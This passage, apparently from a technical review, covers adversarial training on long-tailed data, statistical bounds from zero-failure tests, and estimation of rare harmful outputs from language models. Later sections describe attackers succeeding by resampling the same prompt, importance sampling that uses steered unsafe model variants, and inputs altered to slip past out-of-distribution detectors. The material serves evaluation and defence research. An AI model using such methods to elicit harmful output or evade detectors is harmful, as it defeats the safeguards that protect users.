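Adjusting the outputs for class size adds 12 points of clean accuracy but only 2.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attacker can still change the network's prediction on most of the images it newly gets right. The cosine classifier, which uses only the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, has the smallest boundary error but lower robust accuracy than no rebalancing.

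RoBal, the method Wu and colleagues built from these findings, combines a cosine classifier with size-dependent margins between classes and adds a penalty when predictions differ between the clean and attacked versions of an image. It reached 74.51% clean accuracy and 32.04% under AutoAttack, 3.9 points more than plain adversarial training.

### A false gain from rescaling

The last method in the table divides each class's weights by a power of the class size. It performs best under PGD, where it appears to add almost ten points of robust accuracy, but it adds only 0.08 points under AutoAttack.

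The reason lies in how PGD finds its direction. In terms of the features that feed the last layer of the network, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(W_i-W_y)$$

where y is the correct class, W_i is the weight vector of class i, and p_i is the probability the network assigns to it. Normally the most plausible wrong class has the largest p_i, so the attack heads towards that class. If someone shrinks all the outputs, the probabilities become nearly equal and the attack heads towards the average of all classes instead. This direction is the same at every step, so an attack of 20 steps is hardly better than an attack with one. If someone inflates the outputs, the correct class gets a probability close to 1, the other p_i go to zero, and the gradient vanishes.

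Wu and colleagues showed this by multiplying all the weights of a trained classifier by the same number. This cannot change any answer, because the largest output stays the largest. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD rose whether they scaled the weights up or down.

RoBal has a milder form of the same problem. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) multiplied RoBal's outputs by 10 while computing the attack, and RoBal's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 38.46% to 33.54%. The paper's own method, REAT, scored 36.20%, so the correction moved RoBal from ahead of REAT to behind it. RoBal's cosine classifier is the likely cause. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) added a cosine classifier to a simpler method, and accuracy rose from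 31.91% to 34.73% under PGD but fell from 29.48% to 28.43% under AutoAttack.

### Balanced Softmax and data augmentation

Yue and colleagues took RoBal apart and found that one component did nearly all the work. This is the Balanced Softmax loss, the size adjustment during training from the table above:

$$L=-\log\frac{n_y^{\tau}\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\,e^{z_i}}$$

Here z_i is the network's output for class i, n_i is the number of training images in that class, and τ is usually 1. During training, the loss raises the outputs of large classes relative to small ones, so the network doesn't have to learn a preference for large classes. Removing this adjustment at test time puts the threshold in the two-class example back at 0. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, Balanced Softmax alone reached 29.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29.54% for the full RoBal method. An epoch (one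 pass through the training data) took 21 seconds with Balanced Softmax alone and 39 seconds with RoBal.

Yue and colleagues also noticed that RoBal's published code lowered the learning rate much faster than the paper described, to about 10⁻²⁶ by the end. The network had practically stopped learning, which hid robust overfitting, a common problem where accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. The problem appeared with the schedule given in the paper.

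The usual remedy is data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating them, shearing them or altering their brightness. Earlier studies on balanced data had found that this prevents overfitting without otherwise improving robustness. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, it prevented overfitting and also improved robustness. At an imbalance ratio of 50, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.78% to 34.24% on ResNet-18 and from 32.80% to 37.15% on WideResNet-34-10. Variety seems to matter more than any particular change. Of the 14 operations in one augmentation scheme, only contrast helped when used alone, but robustness increased with the number of operations used together. Three operations that were harmful alone helped in combination.

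Yue and colleagues report a gain of 6.66 points over RoBal, measured against the 30.49% they got when they ran RoBal themselves. Against the 32.04% that Wu and colleagues published for RoBal, the gain is 5.1 points.

### REAT

Li and colleagues started from the attacks that a network meets during training. On long-tailed data, the network misreads most adversarial examples as one of the head classes, so it gets little practice with attacks that end anywhere else. REAT counts how many adversarial examples the network assigned to each class in the last epoch. From this count n_i and the class size N_i, it computes an "effective number", which grows with n_i but levels off:

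$$E_i=\frac{1-\beta_i^{\,n_i}}{1-\beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{N_i-1}{N_i}$$

In the next epoch, it multiplies the loss that the attack maximises by a weight inversely proportional to E_i. A separate penalty pushes the features of tail classes away from those of all other classes.

It is unclear how the weights could change the attack. As printed, they multiply the whole loss on each example by a positive number. This leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged, and the standard PGD step for an L∞ limit uses only that sign. The measured effect is also small. At an imbalance ratio of 50 on ResNet-18, Balanced Softmax reached 31.15% under AutoAttack (standard error 0.49 points), 31.68% with the weights (standard error 0.33 points), and 32.08% with the weights and the penalty.

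### Self-distillation

Cho and colleagues train two networks of the same design. The first, the teacher, receives ordinary adversarial training on a balanced dataset, made by repeating images from small classes and dropping images from large ones. At an imbalance ratio of 50, every class ends up with 2,500 images, which means 25 copies of each image in the smallest class and half the images in the largest. The second network then trains on the full long-tailed data with Balanced Softmax and an extra term that pushes its output on an attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean version.

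Their paper, unlike most on the subject, gives figures for the rarest class, which on CIFAR-10 is trucks. The table shows their results for several methods run on ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 50, without the stronger augmentation. "Weight perturbation" is a general defence that also disturbs the network's weights during training and does not adjust for class size. The best epoch is the one with the highest overall accuracy under PGD.

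| Method | Overall, AutoAttack | Overall, 20-step PGD | Trucks, PGD, best epoch | Trucks, PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 27.57% | 29.30% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Weight perturbation | 30.35% | 32.42% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| RoBal | 28.83% | 35.33% | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Balanced Softmax | 32.27% | 35.87% | 22.0% | 8.7% |
| REAT | 32.45% | 35.98% | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| Self-distillation | 34.32% | 38.85% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

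Weight perturbation has higher overall accuracy than RoBal under AutoAttack, so anyone choosing by that measure would prefer it, even though it protects only one truck image in 500. The balanced test set does not prevent this, because trucks are still only a tenth of its images.

The abstract reports an improvement of 20.3 points for the rarest class, but this compares self-distillation with RoBal at the last epoch, after RoBal has overfitted. At the best epoch the improvement is 3.8 points. The figures for rare classes come from PGD alone, though, and RoBal's overall accuracy is 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Its 33.1% for trucks is therefore probably too high, and the real improvement is probably larger.

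Augmentation and self-distillation seem to provide much of the same benefit. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 10, Balanced Softmax protected 12.4% of images in the ten rarest classes against PGD. Augmentation raised this to 16.8% and self-distillation to 17.9%, but the best combination of both reached only 18.0%. The combination helped more with overall accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 20.08%, compared with 18.73% for self-distillation and at most 18.66% for augmentation.

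### Adaptive perturbation

The methods so far attack every training image with the same ε. Zhang and colleagues use a larger ε for rare classes, which forces the network to keep its boundary further away from them:

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}\,\varepsilon$$

K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, P(y) is the frequency of class y, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. RobustLT uses an α of 0.3. With an imbalance ratio of 50, the largest class then trains against an ε of 5.6/255 and the smallest against about 12.9/255, while the average over all training images stays at 8/255. RobustLT also raises ε gradually from zero during the first part of training, so the attacks change less abruptly from one epoch to the next.

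Zhang and colleagues prove for two Gaussian classes that a suitable pair of ε values removes the imbalance completely, provided the classes are far enough apart. The classes in the example above are too close together. A threshold of 0 would require

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{common}})^2-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{rare}})^2=2\ln 5\approx 3.2$$

and the left-hand side cannot exceed 1 as long as both values lie between 0 and 1. The proof therefore offers no help where the classes overlap most, which is also where the rare class loses most.

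The method did help on images. The table shows the effect of adding it to Balanced Softmax with augmentation, using a large network (WideResNet-28-10) on long-tailed CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues count the eight smallest of the ten classes as the tail, so these figures are not comparable with those for trucks.

| Imbalance ratio | Method | Overall | Eight smallest classes |
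|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Balanced Softmax with augmentation | 46.42% | 39.86% |
| 10 | The same with RobustLT | 48.86% | 44.43% |
| 100 | Balanced Softmax with augmentation | 34.94% | 26.39% |
| 100 | The same with RobustLT | 39.25% | 32.28% |

At a ratio of 100, these averages imply that robust accuracy for the two largest classes fell from about 69% to about 67% after the change. Robust accuracy in the tail rose by almost six points but was still only half that of the two largest classes. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

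At a ratio of 50, overall accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.57% to 37.49%. Yue and colleagues had reported 37.15% for the unmodified method on a somewhat deeper network, so part of the improvement may depend on how well each team tuned the baseline.

### Unequal protection with equal numbers

All of these remedies treat class size as the problem, but classes differ in robustness even when they are the same size. On balanced CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that clean accuracy differed only slightly between classes while robust accuracy differed widely, with birds, cats and deer clearly the weakest. The features of the weak classes were more spread out and partly overlapped with those of other classes. Yue and colleagues cite four studies that reported such disparities on balanced data, the first being *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021) by Xu and colleagues.

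The two-class example can reproduce this. Make both classes equally common, keep the means at −1 and +1, and give the second class a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The best single threshold for clean accuracy is 0.24, and under an attack with an ε of 0.5 it correctly classifies 77% of the first class and 55% of the second. The best threshold for robust accuracy is 0.68, which raises the first figure to 88% and lowers the second to 46%. Overall robust accuracy rises from 66% to 67%, but the class that was already worse off again loses accuracy. Adversarial training sacrifices accuracy on whichever class is harder to defend, and rarity is only one reason a class can be harder to defend.

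Balanced Softmax cannot correct this. When all classes are the same size, it adds the same amount to every output, which changes nothing. On long-tailed data, it can favour the wrong class. Cats are the fourth-largest class in long-tailed CIFAR-10, with more than 13 times as many images as trucks, so methods based on class size treat them as having a fairly good supply of data. Yue and colleagues found that cats remained the least robust class, with or without their improvements.

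The benchmark makes the classes progressively smaller in their conventional order, so the three hardest, birds, cats and deer, are the third, fourth and fifth largest, and none is among the five rarest. The tail results in this literature therefore mostly show how well a method protects a rare class that would be relatively easy to defend with enough data. They provide little evidence about a class that is both rare and hard.

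Some recent work uses class difficulty instead of class size. Cho and colleagues note that their method ignores difficulty and leave it for future research. Zhang and colleagues tested CFA and DAFA, two methods that others had developed to even out robustness on balanced data. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 10, plain adversarial training protected 13.28% of images in the 80 smallest classes against PGD. CFA raised this to 15.41%, DAFA to 15.23% and RobustLT to 16.32%. The two methods designed for unequal difficulty achieved about two-thirds of the gain of RobustLT, which was designed for unequal size. This suggests that the two problems overlap. None of the papers in this group tested the two approaches together.

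Rebalancing also cannot supply missing information. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with self-distillation, robust accuracy under PGD for the ten rarest classes fell from 20.9% at an imbalance ratio of 5 to 17.6% at 10, 13.3% at 20 and 5.2% at 50. At a ratio of 50, the smallest class has only ten photographs, and repeating each one 25 times gives the network no new examples of that class.

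## Rare cases and what testing cannot rule out

An engineer can find a rare class by counting labels, but a rare kind of example within a common class is harder to notice because it has the same label as the others. Ten thousand photographs of stop signs may include three taken at dusk with a branch in front, and nobody has recorded which three. Rebalancing by class size doesn't help, since stop signs are already a large class.

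### Memorising single examples

A classifier that meets a rare kind of image only once in training has little to generalise from. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it may then have to memorise the image's label to come close to the best possible accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from various angles and against various backgrounds. The memorisation value of a training example measures how much the model's answer on it depends on having trained on it:

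$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained on all examples}\big]-\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained without example } i\big]$$

Suppose one of n training examples is the only one of its kind. If that kind makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising the example's label lowers the error rate by about 1/n, because it helps with future inputs of the same kind. If the kind is far rarer, the example is an outlier and memorising its label gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so it can only be sure of getting the useful labels by memorising the outliers' labels too.

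Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each such kind makes up 0.47/n of the population on average. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which increases its error rate by

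$$0.17\,n\times 0.9\times\frac{0.47}{n}\approx 7\ \text{percentage points}$$

Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15% here.

The argument depends on how little the other examples reveal about a label. In this calculation they reveal nothing, but a photograph of a rare bird usually still looks like a bird. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such theory applies to typical datasets, though there is some direct evidence that it does. When Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from the training set, accuracy dropped significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, atypical images in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, one from the training set and one from the test set, where removing the training image made the network much worse at classifying the test image.

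### Atypical images in adversarial training

Memorising rare examples helps a model much less when someone attacks it. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) classed a CIFAR-100 training image as atypical if its memorisation value was above 0.15, as about 40% were. They classed a test image as atypical if the network's accuracy on it depended to the same degree on an atypical training image. They then ran adversarial training with PGD at an ε of 8/255.

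The networks learned almost all the atypical training images, and the larger network also withstood attacks on nearly all of them. On atypical test images, clean accuracy gradually rose to almost 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% throughout training. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness needs more examples than clean accuracy, because a rare kind of image with only one or two examples is effectively a tiny dataset.

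The atypical images also did some harm. A ResNet-18 trained without them reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all of them lowered these figures to 85% and 44%. Ordinary training did not show this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that some atypical images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, and that memorising them blurs the two classes. Their measurement of this is hard to interpret. They report that the "cosine distance" between the features of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59, but the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes had moved apart.

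### Zero failures in n tests

Xu and colleagues could measure a 10% robust accuracy because CIFAR-100 has so many atypical images. Often a test set has only a handful of examples of a rare kind, and the defence passes on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large } n$$

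If a system has zero failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million inputs. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have revealed at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With zero failures in five tests, the upper bound is 45%.

Both bounds can come from the same test set. A kind of input that makes up one in 2,000 will appear about five times among 10,000 random inputs. If a defence fails on 45% of that kind and on nothing else, its overall failure rate is 0.0225%, which is below the overall bound. To lower the bound for the rare kind to 1%, a tester needs 299 examples of it, which would take about 600,000 random inputs to find. She could collect the examples deliberately with much less effort, but only if she knows that the kind exists.

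If the attack used to test a defence succeeds on only half of the vulnerable inputs, the bound on the share of vulnerable inputs doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%.

### Kinds that have not appeared yet

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next input will be of a kind that has not appeared so far:

$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

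Here n is the number of inputs seen and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This works because, if the n inputs arrive in random order, the last one is of a new kind exactly when no other input is of that kind, and the chance of that is N₁/n. The next input should be of a new kind about as often.

In Feldman's example, 17% of the training examples are each the only one of their kind, so about 17% of future inputs belong to kinds missing from the training set. Guessing among ten classes gets nine-tenths of these wrong, so no learner can avoid the resulting 15% error rate.

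The 0.03% bound covers unseen kinds of failure, because random tests include them at their true frequency. They become a problem when developers repair a defence and reuse the same tests. Suppose 10,000 tests of a prompt filter produce 12 failures, each of a different kind. The developers fix those 12 kinds, rerun the tests and see no failures. They can't claim a bound of 0.03%, because they have fitted the filter to the tests. The Good–Turing estimate for unseen kinds of failure is 12/10,000, so about 0.12% of future inputs would still cause a new kind of failure, unless the repairs happened to fix those too.

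The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the tester treats every photograph as its own kind, N₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%.

### Three premises of the bound

The zero-failure bound holds only if the tests are independent, inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs, and nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.

Tests are often correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. An engineer may have 10,000 video frames from only 50 drives. If the cause of a failure, such as a low sun, lasts for a whole drive, she effectively has 50 tests and an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. Prompts written from a few templates have the same problem.

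A change in the distribution of inputs can turn a negligible failure into a common one. If a defence fails on 45% of inputs of a certain kind, and that kind makes up one input in 2,000, those failures add only 0.0225 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If one input in five is of that kind, they add 9 points.

An attacker who has found an input that works can simply send it every time, so the failure rate on random inputs hardly matters. Even an attacker with no skill gains from repetition. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

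$$1-(1-p)^k$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, an attacker making 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the tests do not rule out a success within the next 10,000 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, while an attacker who learns from each refusal gets through sooner.

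Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attacker can succeed by repeating a prompt unchanged. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without using a jailbreak (a trick for getting round safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

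An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag something for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge must wrongly flag Olmo's answers less often than that, because Olmo's figure was 17.9%, but it might wrongly flag another model's answers more often.

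### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, a tester with 65,000 samples will almost certainly see none. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and correcting for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

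If q makes a failing input a thousand times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) and treated one specific next token as the "failure". They used 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) to establish the target tokens' probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times.

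Both importance-sampling methods use gradients to find input tokens that make the target output more likely. One treats each input position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can account for combinations of tokens, and it did better on larger models. Neither method works if it cannot find any input that causes the failure.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) needs no such input. It records the model's internal activations just before the output layer for random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token. The method is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

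Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than QLD, and both more accurate than ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

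Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, works in stages, each time keeping the activations closest to producing the target token and generating similar ones from them. The estimate is the product of the proportions kept at each stage, so thirty stages that each keep half would give about one in a billion. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. QLD scored better on a measure that penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

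The reference values are uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and have no results for models with more than four layers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They created an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from it, and reweighted them to match the original model. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

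### Forecasting from the worst queries

With many different queries, most of the risk usually comes from the few that are most likely to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst query will be among many more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score:

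$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to get the forecast. For example, suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the exponent by a third. Continuing that pattern gives a probability of about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

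Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

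Most of these experiments saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation assumes that the top of the distribution follows the straight line and ten points are enough to find its slope. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas public models receive billions of queries a day. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

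### Attacks on uncertainty

If a model could recognise the inputs it is likely to get wrong, it could pass them to a person, and nobody would need to list the rare kinds in advance. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, by Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, illustrates two sources of uncertainty. One is noise, as when a handwritten "5" looks exactly like an "S". The other is lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, as when someone can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous. Rare kinds of input mostly cause epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually measure noise by the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all classes get the same probability. They often measure epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions vary between different models that fit the training data.

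An attacker can target either measure. An over-confidence attack changes an input within ε to make the model as certain as possible, so that the system accepts an input that a person should have checked. An under-confidence attack makes the model uncertain about ordinary inputs, which gives reviewers too many to check.

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training already protects against both. Suppose an input belongs to class A with true probability z, and an attack can shift the model's output by β. They show that the best output after adversarial training is

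$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With z at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the model gives class A a probability of 0.74. It is less confident than it should be, but an attacker can move its uncertainty over a smaller range. Ledda and colleagues report supporting results from RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the derivation measures uncertainty by entropy and assumes enough data for the label frequencies at each input to match the true probabilities. It therefore applies to cases like the "5" and the "S", and offers no guarantee for a kind of input that appeared once or never in training.

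Out-of-distribution detectors address the lack of knowledge more directly. They score how closely each input resembles the training data and flag it if the score is below a threshold. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 detectors that engineers can add to a trained classifier. The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, tests detectors on unfamiliar objects and natural changes in the images, but not on adversarial examples. Lorenz and colleagues rate two of the 16 as partly robust to adversarial examples and none as fully robust. These examples are hard to detect because an image of a stop sign with a little added noise still shows the same kind of object as the training images.

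The attacks in this comparison targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can target it too, for instance by altering an unfamiliar input until it scores as familiar. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes of this kind got past many detectors and adversarial training gave little protection.

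## Distribution shift: whether image defences hold on new data

A company that sells a traffic-sign classifier in a second country usually ships the model it already has. Ding and colleagues didn't test this case, because they retrained their models on every altered dataset. To test it, researchers would need to train a model on one distribution and then, without retraining it, attack it on images from another.

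Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models under two kinds of distribution shift. They took 187 models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. Nearly all belong to three settings: 396 CIFAR-10 models defending against L∞ attacks with an ε of 8/255, 239 CIFAR-10 models defending against L2 attacks with an ε of 0.5, and 56 ImageNet models defending against L∞ attacks with an ε of 4/255. In a dataset shift, the images change but the attack is the one the model trained against. In a threat shift, the images come from the original test set but the attack is new.

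### How the benchmark averages its scores

The benchmark contains 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The other eight are new collections of images, four for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models, so each model faces 19 shifts. Two of the CIFAR-10 collections repeat the original collection process with new photographs, one uses ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, and one consists of artistic renderings. The ImageNet collections include ObjectNet, which varies background, rotation and viewpoint, and ImageNet-A, which contains images that ordinary networks often misclassify.

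A model's score under dataset shift gives half the weight to corruptions and half to new collections:

$$R_{\text{shift}}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5}R_{ij}+\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}R_k\right)$$

Here R_ij is the robust accuracy under corruption i at severity j, and R_k is the robust accuracy on collection k. Each new collection counts for an eighth of the score and each type of corruption for a thirtieth, so a model that lost an extra 30 points of robust accuracy in fog would lose one point from its overall score.

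AutoAttack is too slow to run the 80 evaluations each model needs, so Li and colleagues used a faster attack, MM5, and checked it against AutoAttack on the RobustBench models. Their results differed by 0.16 points on average on the original data, and by at most 0.4 points for ten models on shifted data. Using MM5 therefore does not distort the comparison between original and shifted images.

### How much robustness the models lose

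Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ limit, 20 points for those with an L2 limit, and 27 points for the ImageNet models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ group, which had trained on extra synthetic images, fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. Part of this drop is unrelated to the attack, because the model's clean accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%. But the attack also succeeded more often on images that the model had classified correctly, with its success rate rising from 24% on the original data to 42% after the shift.

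Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more robustness under distribution shift, so progress on the original data brings diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points. In their main CIFAR-10 table, the leading model lost 26 points, while the least robust lost 18, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the leading model kept a larger proportion of its original robustness, 63% compared with 58%.

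The average hides large differences between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ limit, the mean fall was 38 points on artistic renderings, 32 under changes of contrast and 30 in fog. The average can also hide a single model's failure under particular shifts. One model trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. It lost 43 and 38 points under two other kinds of noise, where the averages were 12 and 8. These excess losses total 98 points, but each shift has a weight of one thirtieth, so they lower the model's score by only 3.3 points. Someone choosing a model for a camera with a noisy sensor would need the figures for each kind of noise.

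HAT may not be the cause, since none of the three other HAT-trained models on RobustBench collapsed. Models trained with the data augmentation schemes AutoAugment or IDBH, however, consistently collapsed under noise. Li and colleagues suspect an image transformation that only these two schemes use, but they have not identified it.

The threat shifts are six attacks not used in training. One raises ε, and one measures the change with a different distance. PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two pictures look. ReColor alters colours, and StAdv distorts the image spatially. The mean falls in the three settings were 18, 42 and 22 points. The larger ε accounts for part of these falls.

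### A linear trend

A model's robust accuracy on the original data is a good guide to its robust accuracy on shifted data. Li and colleagues found that for most dataset shifts, a straight line relating the two accounted for more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had already found such a relation for clean accuracy. When they plotted 1,060 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy on the original test set and on a newly collected one, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The relation could easily have failed to hold for robust accuracy, which often falls as clean accuracy rises.

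The fit was poorer for noise, fog, contrast, artistic renderings and ImageNet-A. Among unseen attacks, robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to a larger ε or a different distance fairly well, but for the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ limit it hardly predicted robustness to LPA or StAdv. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not predict robust accuracy under shift, so an evaluator who wants to forecast it has to run the attack on the original data first.

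For the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ limit, the published figures imply approximately this line, in percentage points:

$$R_{\text{shift}}\approx 0.71\,R_{\text{original}}-5.2$$

A defence that scores ten points higher on the original test set therefore scores about seven points higher on shifted data. The corresponding gain is about five points for ImageNet and only one for ImageNet images in fog.

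Effective robustness is a model's measured score under shift minus the score the line predicts. The leading model scored 44.4% against a predicted 45.2%, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points. For the HAT model that failed under noise, it is about −3.1 points. A positive value means that a model is more robust on new data than others that are equally robust on the original data, but its robustness may still be low. A network trained only against colour changes had an effective robustness of +2.6 points, yet withstood attacks on only 3.4% of shifted images.

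### Techniques that beat the trend

Most techniques move a model along the line but barely lift it above that line. Training on extra data raised one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy under dataset shift from 35.9% to 42.8%, but its effective robustness rose by only 0.4 points. Using larger networks had a similar effect. On ImageNet, however, switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer raised effective robustness from −1.3 to +1.5 points.

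Four variants of adversarial training clearly beat the trend under unseen attacks. VR penalises differences in how the network responds to different changes to an image, HE uses a cosine classifier, MMA is designed to move the decision boundary away from each training image, and AS combines two networks. The table compares them with a network given ordinary adversarial training.

| Method | Robust accuracy, original CIFAR-10 | Effective robustness, dataset shift | Effective robustness, unseen attacks |
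|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.4% | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| VR | 49.9% | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| HE | 53.8% | −0.7 | +16.2 |
| MMA | 41.9% | 0.0 | +10.7 |
| AS | 69.5% | −1.0 | +9.4 |

Only VR helped with both new images and new attacks, but its clean accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The large gains of HE and AS under unseen attacks need checking, because cosine classifiers like the one in HE looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack on long-tailed data. Li and colleagues compared MM5 with AutoAttack, but they used settings from earlier papers for the four attacks based on appearance, colour and distortion.

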